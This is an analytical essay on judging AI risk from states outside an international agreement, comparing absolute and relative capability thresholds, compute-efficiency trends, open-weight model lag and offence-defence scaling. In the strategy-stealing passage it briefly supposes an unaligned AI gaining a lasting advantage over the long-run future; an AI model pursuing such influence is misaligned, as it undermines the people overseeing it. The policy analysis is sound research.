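# Absolute and Relative Capability Thresholds in Judging AI Risk from States Outside an Agreement

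## States outside an agreement and how they catch up

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) binds only the states that join it. Suppose several states, home to the most capable developers, agree to cap the AI systems that anyone on their territory may build. One state with a serious AI industry stays out, and its best model performs about as well as the members' best models did eight months earlier. The members have to judge whether this state has become dangerous.

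Members of an agreement can judge the risk from a state outside it by testing what its model can do, for instance whether it gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. They would then be applying an *absolute threshold*, a fixed level of capability at which a system counts as dangerous, whatever capabilities others have. They can also measure how far the state is behind the leading systems. A *relative threshold* is a set distance from those systems within which a follower counts as dangerous. The rationale is that stronger systems can defend against weaker ones.

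Absolute and relative thresholds can give conflicting answers. If the members' models became useful to weapon-makers a year ago, an outsider eight months behind probably has a useful model too, but a relative threshold of six months would not class it as dangerous. Conversely, when nobody's models can do much harm, an outsider level with the members crosses the relative threshold but stays well under the absolute one.

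### Terms

A *non-party* is a state that has not joined an agreement limiting AI, together with the developers working in its territory. The *leaders* are the developers and states with the most capable systems at a given time, and they are usually assumed to be inside the agreement. The *capability lag* is the time between a leader first reaching a capability and a given follower reaching it.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic efficiency* is the performance that a given amount of compute yields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better training data accounts for part of the gain, perhaps most of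 it.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including what someone with bad intentions could do with it. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must invest to offset a given investment by an attacker. This balance matters here because a lead protects the leaders only where they can afford to defend themselves.

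### Routes to capability

A non-party can train its own models, the route that most of the quantitative research concerns, or it can download an open-weight model. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, because the developer can no longer set terms of use or withdraw access (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Running the model is not much of an obstacle either, since models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI.

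A state's intelligence service may also steal the parameters of a leading developer's best model, which would almost eliminate the state's lag overnight.

The remaining way for a non-party to catch up is through models that a developer hosts on its own servers. The developer can monitor users or cut them off, but a non-party can collect the model's answers to its queries and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute.

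Only the first of these routes requires the non-party to pay for a large training run. Members that monitor its data centres and count its chips could miss a capability it gained by downloading or stealing a model.

### One efficiency gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown built a small formal model of the training route. It starts from money. An actor invests *i* dollars, and the hardware of the day converts this into a budget of *b* operations:

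b = fₕ(i)

The function fₕ is hardware price performance, in operations per dollar. Algorithms then convert the operations into performance, *p*:

p = fₐ(b)

Here fₐ is algorithmic efficiency. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the whole chain from money to performance:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Both functions rise over time because newer chips perform more operations for the same money and newer algorithms achieve better performance with the same number of operations. In this model, *performance* means only an objective measure, such as a language model's error on text it has not seen. *Capabilities* are what a system can do in the world, and they may appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly.

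According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), each year hardware yields about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these reduce the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.9 per year. A model that cost $100 million to train costs about $26 million a year later, so an actor with $30 million to spend can afford it for the first time. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same efficiency gain lets an actor that still has $100 million train a model that would have cost $390 million the year before, which they call the *performance effect*.

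The access effect can be very large for an old task. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how capabilities spread by following three actors towards an unspecified "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor has a moderate budget, and an individual has very little. At time 0 none of them can train a model with the capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then the large investor's models are well beyond Capability X. The result gives some support to an absolute threshold, because the dangerous capability eventually reaches every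 actor, and to a relative one, because the large investor is still ahead when it does.

The result depends on three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. The first is that each actor's investment stays constant. Leaders have raised theirs quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. The second is that every actor gets the same efficiency gains, although leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. Relaxing either of these assumptions widens the lead. The third is that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing it narrows the lead, for the reasons given above.

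A ceiling on performance also narrows the gap between leaders and others. Once the leaders' models are as good at a task as they can usefully be, further efficiency gains do little for the leaders, while the access effect keeps bringing others up to their level. Pilz and colleagues have in mind technical and practical ceilings, such as the near-perfect accuracy that software has already reached in reading handwritten digits, whereas an agreement would impose a ceiling by law. If it caps the capability of members' models, the leaders stop advancing and any non-party that keeps working must close the gap. If it caps training compute instead, members' models keep improving as algorithms improve, but a non-party can build larger data centres than the cap allows and may eventually overtake them. The reassuring part of the result, that leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread, therefore does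 not hold under an agreement that binds only the leaders.

### How fast the requirement falls

How long members have before outside states catch up depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

The most widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 3× a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, which later writers round up. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. It leaves out post-training, the later tuning that produced the "reasoning" models of 2024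 and after, so it is best read as an estimate of past progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then measured the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Averaged over three such families, capability rose 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained a further 0.297 units a year that their additional compute could not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 5.9.

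A small change in the 0.168 has a large effect on the result of this calculation. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies 4× a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family implies 20×. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 estimate was so different.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has also drafted an agreement of this kind. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those models over time. The median slope was 16× a year and a weighted average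 was close to 60×. His overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wanted to measure the rate of catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls for everyone else once someone has reached it. That includes distillation and any other help that followers get from existing models, so he kept distilled models in his data. Ho and colleagues removed them because the compute of the final training run understates the total compute behind such a model. Catch-up is the more relevant quantity for judging a non-party. But a non-party that has lost access to the leaders' models cannot distil from them, so its rate should be nearer to the estimate that leaves distillation out.

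The rest of the disagreement is about noise. Each of Scher's lines rests on few models, and the slopes range from 2× a year at one score level to nearly 30,000× at another. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two models notorious for using compute inefficiently were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections stand. Newer models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and some benchmark questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, where Scher's method does not count it.

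Even so, Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up, and the two made fairly close forecasts for the year from September 2025. Scher expected a 20-fold fall at one score level, and Shah expected about 13-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. A planner who needs one number could reasonably use a tentative estimate between 10× and 20×. The 60× figure depends too heavily on a few steep lines to serve as a central estimate, but it is a reasonable bad case.

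A non-party might fall short of the general rate of progress for two reasons. First, much of the efficiency in AI development seems to be private know-how, which a non-party would have to steal or rediscover. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for the same capability, while the improvements they all share came to only 7.5× over the study period. Second, some gains grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of a new algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If much of the measured progress is of this type, developers with little compute benefit less from it.

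Restricting compute would not slow algorithmic research much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two prominent open-weight models and estimated the compute used to develop each. A limit of eight H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a modern data centre, would still have allowed about half of them. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true requirements were higher, but he expects researchers short of compute would learn to use less.

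### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a state outside the agreement can use only 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the state must wait log 100 / log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time for the requirement to halve | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
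|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

The table assumes that the non-party's compute stays fixed. If the non-party instead doubles its compute every year while the requirement falls 3× per year, it waits 2.6 years, the same as with fixed compute and a requirement that falls 6× per year.

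A drop of this size has arguably already happened within five months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though it marks that figure as speculative. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025, is 4.2 × 10²⁴. The two models are about a point apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This comparison overstates the rate of progress, since GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, scored higher and, on an equally speculative estimate, took far less compute. But it does show that the compute the first developer used is a poor guide to how much the next one will need.

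Any rule based on training compute needs regular revision. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the compute thresholds above which states monitor training have to fall as training becomes more efficient. It adds that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### The lag of open-weight models

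Comparing released models is a more direct way to gauge catching up. In its latest general measurement, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The capability gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In its previous measurement, in October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

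Four months is not a reliable estimate of a typical non-party's lag, partly because the figure depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training towards the public tests, knowingly or not. Some of the difference may instead come from outside hosting companies running these models badly, which would make the private gap look too large. The lag on cyber tasks is also longer than Epoch's general figure.

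A short lag in months can also hide a large gap in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the index used, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders passed the follower's current level, so it doesn't show how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level.

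OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers have all released open-weight models, which states outside an agreement can download. While such releases continue, any state with the hardware to run these models is at most about as far behind the frontier as the best of them. A state with a strong secret programme or stolen parameters may be much closer. An agreement could widen the gap by ending members' open releases and closing their hosted models to outsiders.

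A lag in months would also mean something different if the members froze their models at today's level. A non-party that reached that level two years later would have a capability lag of two years, even though its systems would then be as good as the members'.

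## What absolute and relative thresholds measure

Three questions about a non-party are separate: how long ago the leaders passed its capability level, how far ahead they are now, and whether the non-party can do serious harm. Some notation helps distinguish them.

Let L(t) be the capability of the leaders' best system at time t, and N(t) the capability of the non-party's best system. C is a fixed capability level that the members have judged dangerous, and g is a fixed gap. D(t) is the capability of the AI system behind the strongest attack that defences at time t can withstand. Defences here are everything that hinders an attacker, from patched software to vaccine stocks. For now, all of these capabilities lie on a single scale.

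Under the absolute test, a non-party is dangerous once its best system reaches the fixed level:

N(t) ≥ C

Under the relative test, it is dangerous once its distance from the leaders has shrunk to the set gap:

L(t) − N(t) ≤ g

Under a *threshold adjusted for defences*, it is dangerous once its best system could support an attack that present defences would not stop:

N(t) > D(t)

The adjusted test comes closest to what the members want to know, but D is very hard to measure. The absolute and relative tests are rough substitutes that don't require measuring it, and each relies on an assumption about how D behaves.

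If defences never change, the members can set C at the level those defences withstand. Then D(t) = C, and the adjusted test is the same as the absolute one. If defences instead improve as fast as the leaders' systems, staying a constant distance g behind them, then D(t) = L(t) − g, and the adjusted test becomes N(t) > L(t) − g. This rearranges to L(t) − N(t) < g, which is the relative test except for a state exactly g behind the leaders.

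The second substitution also shows that g should equal how far defences trail the leaders' best systems, so it should be large where defences are slow to install. A round figure such as six months is unjustified unless someone has checked it against actual defences.

Neither assumption about D holds everywhere. Some defences improve with AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes "societal readiness" among its safeguards, which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching critical infrastructure quickly. But *Small models, big threats* (2026) cautions that defensive models, though promising against cyber attacks and faked media, may be of little use against threats that favour the attacker.

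Most cases probably lie in between, with defences rising by some fraction *a* of whatever the leaders gain:

D(t) = D₀ + a(L(t) − L₀)

Here D₀ and L₀ are the starting values. Setting *a* to 0 gives the absolute test's assumption, and setting it to 1 gives the relative test's. For any value below 1, a non-party that follows steadily advancing leaders at a constant distance will eventually get past the defences, and the value of *a* only determines how long that takes.

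The word "withstand" also includes limiting the harm from an attack that succeeds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models society's defences as lowering either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm expected if it does. A stock of vaccines does not prevent the release of a pathogen, but it may save most of the people who would otherwise have died. Members therefore have to decide how much damage they will accept before they can set a value for D.

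### Where the two tests disagree

For example, C could be the level at which a model gives a novice real help in making a known pathogen, and the relative threshold could be six months.

| | Near the leaders | Far behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **At or above C** | The leaders reached C a year ago. The non-party is three months behind, so it reached C nine months ago. | The leaders reached C three years ago. The non-party is two years behind, so it reached C a year ago. |
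| **Below C** | Nobody has reached C. The non-party's models are as good as the leaders'. | The leaders reached C six months ago. The non-party is two years behind, so it should reach C in eighteen months. |

Both tests class the non-party as dangerous in the top left cell and as not yet dangerous in the bottom right. In the bottom left, only the relative test classes it as dangerous. A supporter of the absolute test can accept that this state deserves watching, since it will reach C at about the same time as the leaders.

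Only the top right cell is disputed. A supporter of the absolute test would point out that the non-party's model gives a novice as much help as the leaders' models gave two years ago, when they were already past C, and that the leaders' progress since then has not made that help less useful. A supporter of the relative test would reply that the members have had three years to prepare since their own models reached C, with better models to help them. They disagree about whether D has risen above the non-party's level. It may have if the members spent those three years screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines, but it probably hasn't if they only trained better models.

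### A lag of four months

Suppose the leaders gain 15 points a year on some index of capability and reach C, at 150 points, today. The non-party is four months, or 5 points, behind them, so it is at 145 and will reach C in four months. Under the relative test its classification never changes, because the gap stays at 5 points however capable both sides become. If *g* is 7 points, the non-party already counted as dangerous when its models could barely write a sentence. If *g* is 4 points, it will never count as dangerous, even after it reaches C.

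Now let progress double in speed while the lag stays at four months. The same lag is now worth 10 points.

| | Leaders gain 15 points a year | Leaders gain 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in time | 4 months | 4 months |
| Gap in capability | 5 points | 10 points |
| Wait until the non-party reaches C | 4 months | 4 months |
| Verdict if the threshold is 6 months | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Verdict if the threshold is 7 points | Dangerous | Not dangerous |

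Whether months or points are the better unit depends on what limits the defenders. A larger gap in points helps them if they need more capable systems to find the flaws in their software, but not if they need time to install patches.

A numerical example using the fraction *a* illustrates this. Suppose present defences also stand at 150 and rise by half of whatever the leaders gain, or 7.5 points a year at the original speed. The non-party starts 5 points below them and gains on them by 7.5 points a year, so it overtakes them in eight months. At the doubled speed, it starts 10 points below. If defences also rise twice as fast, overtaking them still takes eight months. If defences keep rising at 7.5 points a year because installing them takes as long as before, it takes just over five months.

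Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models, with a gap of 8 points, whereas steady progress of 15 points a year would make the gap 5 points. One likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. If a new release raises the frontier from 150 to 158 points, an open-weight model that scores 151 four months later is four months and 7 points behind. Unusually fast progress would also widen the gap in points. The average open-weight model in Epoch's measurement would count as dangerous under a threshold of six months, but not under a threshold of 7 points.

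Measuring the gap in training compute can lead to yet another conclusion. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, while the leaders' largest training runs grow fivefold a year. Over four months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.2 and the leaders' runs grow by a factor of 1.7. The leaders are then using about 3.7 times as much compute as a non-party needs to match their model of four months ago. If the requirement falls 60-fold a year, the ratio for the same lag is 6.7.

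Members might therefore watch every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call such a rule a "frontier-connected threshold". This rule would catch the non-party in both of these calculations. But it would have missed DeepSeek-V3.2, which came within about a point of Grok 4 on Epoch's index with roughly a hundredth of the compute.

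An agreement with a relative threshold therefore has to specify the unit in which the threshold is measured. If it requires only that a state not come "close to the frontier", members can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* draws a related distinction between two kinds of policy target. Frontier targets are the most advanced systems at any given time, while fixed-capability targets are specific abilities, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. A government can track how fast the field is moving by watching the few developers able to afford the largest training runs. To keep a fixed capability out of reach, it has to watch more people every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper.

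Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by tracking large stocks and enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The same policy tool can therefore work for one target and fail for the other. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from putting eight in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

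Kumar and Manning's forecasts show how quickly the two kinds of list diverge when compute is the measure. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed that level, and Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 to have done so by the end of 2028. To get this range, they projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would instead catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

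The shorter list is easier to administer, but it stays stable by dropping models that are no less dangerous than before. The longer list can miss capable models, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. By 2028, a model with GPT-4's abilities may need too little compute to appear on it.

Toner places hacking infrastructure and making biological weapons among the fixed-capability targets, which puts her on the side of the absolute test for those dangers. She acknowledges the relative argument, with the example of GPT-6-level cyber defence holding off GPT-5-level attacks, and thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to build defences than have governments try to keep it out of everyone else's hands indefinitely, which she thinks would be both ineffective and oppressive.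 Someone can therefore accept an absolute test of danger without accepting that members should try to stop every state that meets it.

Her article is about terrorists and criminals. She leaves aside competition between great powers and the risk that AI systems escape control, and says her argument does not apply to frontier targets.

### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

Absolute and relative thresholds differ in what they compare a system with. What to measure is a separate choice. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures, and give each a different use.

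*Compute thresholds* are easy to apply and can be checked before training starts, but compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use them only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Capability thresholds* are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds* limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of a cyber attack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

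A system can cross a capability threshold without any change in risk. Suppose terrorists make one serious attempt a year to start an epidemic, with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If a new model from a state outside the agreement then raises the chance of success to 2%, but faster detection of outbreaks halves the number who would die, the expected toll is still 100 deaths a year.

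Koessler and colleagues therefore regard risk thresholds as better founded than capability thresholds. They add that developers seem to set capability thresholds mostly by whether a capability could cause disaster, with little regard to how likely that is. They also say these thresholds may be too low if society is strengthening its defences. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. Koessler and colleagues advise setting an acceptable level of risk first, working out which capabilities would exceed it, and then relying mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

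Members should therefore put a date on the C they use to judge non-parties. They can derive C from an acceptable level of risk and their current defences, and raise it when those defences improve. If members revise C often enough, it is in practice an estimate of D.

The adjusted test is still not a full risk threshold, because it leaves out whether anyone would attack. A government whose AI could defeat the members' defences may have good reasons not to use it, such as fear of retaliation, but a terrorist group with the same system may have none. Koessler and colleagues list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors among the factors that determine risk. Members know much less about these factors in a state outside the agreement.

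### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the extra risk that a model creates compared with what people would use without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

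The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

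They also worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the offence-defence balance not changing much as models improved. A relative threshold rests on similar assumptions.

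Marginal risk still differs from the relative test because it compares a non-party's system with the best that attackers could get elsewhere, not the best that defenders have. Suppose a non-party releases a model two years behind the leaders. If better open-weight models are already on the internet, its marginal risk is close to zero. But if the agreement has ended open releases by members, and the open models released earlier are much weaker, the same model could be the most useful one available to terrorists.

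The result also depends on how recent the baseline is. If ten successive models each help attackers a little more than the last, none has a high marginal risk compared with its predecessor, but the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Members who want to know how much risk a non-party has added should therefore use a fixed baseline. Marginal risk is a good guide to whether stopping a particular release would achieve anything, but it can stay low while the world becomes dangerous.

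### Leading in one field

Capability varies by field, although the discussion so far has treated it as a single number. A state can be well behind in general but close to the leaders, or even ahead of them, in one dangerous field. Epoch AI's measurements already show some variation. Open-weight models lag by four months in general, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, the lag was about seven months.

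In these cases the lag in a particular field is longer than the general lag, but it could as easily be shorter for a state that concentrates its effort on that field. Specialised biological models, for instance, can take very little compute to train.

The tests therefore need separate values of L, N, C and D for each field, such as cyber attack or biology. An average over fields would be misleading, because a non-party that is harmless in chemistry may still be dangerous in hacking. Under the adjusted test, a non-party is dangerous if N exceeds D in any one field. Defences will also follow the leaders' progress more closely in some fields than in others, so a relative threshold may be reasonable for one danger and useless for another.

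An absolute test needs a list of fields, and someone has to turn each value of C into something measurable. Shah and colleagues describe doing this for Google DeepMind's own models by linking each capability threshold to a score on a set of tasks. A relative test also needs tasks for each field, but it doesn't require deciding what score is dangerous, which is the most contentious step.

### What members can observe

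All three tests require a value for N, and outsiders can rarely test a non-party's unreleased systems. Members can test any models that the state or its companies release, but the results only give a minimum, because there may be a better unreleased system. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that even with a released model, testers can miss abilities that later training, better prompts or additional tools bring out.

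Compute offers some evidence about systems that members cannot test, but that evidence is getting weaker. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even the architecture of their models and the compute used. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data behind their forecast because the best public database did not yet fully cover that year's models. Compute used by a secret state programme would be even harder to track.

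Members can also estimate when a non-party will reach C from the date their own models did. Suppose their best models reached C in January, and they believe the non-party is between four and ten months behind in the relevant field. They should expect it to reach C between May and November, even without testing any of its models. The forecast depends on the accuracy of the estimated lag, and theft of a leading model would make it wrong immediately. Members also can't use this method under an agreement that keeps their own models below C, because they would have no date to count from and no model at that level to study.

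The relative test is the easiest to apply to released models, because members can give both sides' models the same tasks and compare the scores. They cannot test a non-party's secret systems this way. Ease of use is also part of the appeal of similar definitions in domestic regulation. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by its potential for dangerous capabilities, but some of them would have preferred to define it as development that pushes beyond existing capabilities, which a regulator could identify without first assessing how dangerous a model is.

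The adjusted test looks like the hardest to apply, since members would need to know D as well as N. In some fields they could estimate the result directly by using an older model in place of the non-party's. If they think the non-party is eight months behind, they can have a team attack their own networks with the best model from eight months ago and see whether the team gets in. This works only where a realistic trial is safe. Members can rehearse parts of an epidemic response, but they cannot release a pathogen to test their defences.

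## The argument that leaders' defences stay ahead

The relative test assumes that defences rise as fast as the leaders' best systems. The case for that assumption has five premises:

1. The leaders reach each dangerous capability before the non-party does.
2. They recognise it soon enough to prepare.
3. A stronger system can blunt an attack made with a weaker one.
4. Members install the resulting protection wherever the weaker system could strike, before the non-party gets there.
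5. The leaders keep advancing, so the same happens with the next capability.

If all five premises hold, a non-party that stays behind never has a system that can beat the members' defences (N stays below D), so its absolute level of capability doesn't matter. If one premise fails for some danger, the lead alone doesn't protect the members from that danger.

### Three versions of the argument

Pilz and colleagues derive a cautious version of this argument from their model of falling training costs. In that model, the largest investors still have better models when a dangerous capability spreads, so they could offer tools that find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. Whether this works depends on the offence-defence balance, the size of the capability gap and the law. A defensive system might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a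 human. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean reading their private messages. A government could reasonably refuse to allow either, even if it had the best models.

Toner partly accepts a bolder version of the argument, in which GPT-6-level defences hold off GPT-5-level attacks. She has heard people extend it to biology, where Claude 5's medical knowledge would produce vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4.

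The most general version of this argument comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The name comes from a game theory proof that in some symmetrical games, where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those of the people around it) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. If this also holds between states, leaders with more and better AI can copy whatever a non-party does with its systems and keep their advantage.

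That is some reason to think the leaders will not lose a long competition, but a weak reason to think they will escape harm, because copying an attack does not undo it. If a non-party released a pathogen, the members could release one too and keep their share of influence, but the world would be much worse off.

Christiano also allows exceptions. An unaligned AI that cares more about the distant future than people do could gain a one-time advantage, and people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed a good idea at the time. In the comments, Wei Dai raised the more basic objection that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, so he saw no justification for treating successful copying as the default. Christiano described his assumption as one to adopt for the sake of argument, and members should treat it the same way.

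### Reaching a capability first, and noticing

Leaders will probably reach most dangerous capabilities first, because most should appear in general-purpose models that are expensive to train. Specialised models are an exception. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. A non-party far behind in general-purpose AI could build a specialised model of that size before anyone else thought to.

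A new technique could also remove the lead without anyone training a new model. Toner worries that someone may find a method that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Everyone who had downloaded one would then gain the capability at about the same time as the leaders.

Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, developers may learn of some dangerous capabilities only after releasing a model widely, when malicious users can discover them too. Any delay in noticing a capability shortens the time left to prepare. If the non-party is four months behind and the leaders take three months to notice what their model can do, the members have one month left. They have less if the developer does not share the discovery, which is why Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require leading developers to share such information.

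Good forecasting has the opposite effect, because members can start work on defences before their own models have the capability. Toner points to OpenAI's documentation for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Several of OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. She thinks that forecast was clear enough to begin work on defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two American research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure from cyber attack because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread.

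### More capability on both sides

Even if the leaders notice in time, the argument holds only if their stronger system can stop an attack by the weaker one. That ability can change as both sides improve.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. They start from a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Elsewhere in this discussion, D means the level of attack that defences can withstand, so their A and D are written here as *a* and *d*.

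One of their models concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. Both sides search a system that contains *n* flaws. A unit of effort finds one flaw on average, each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, and nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. A flaw that the defender finds is no longer of use to the attacker. Until either side has found everything, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

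a × (n − d) / n

With ten flaws, the formula gives the following results.

| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws if the defender makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the defender makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws that the defender hasn't found. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

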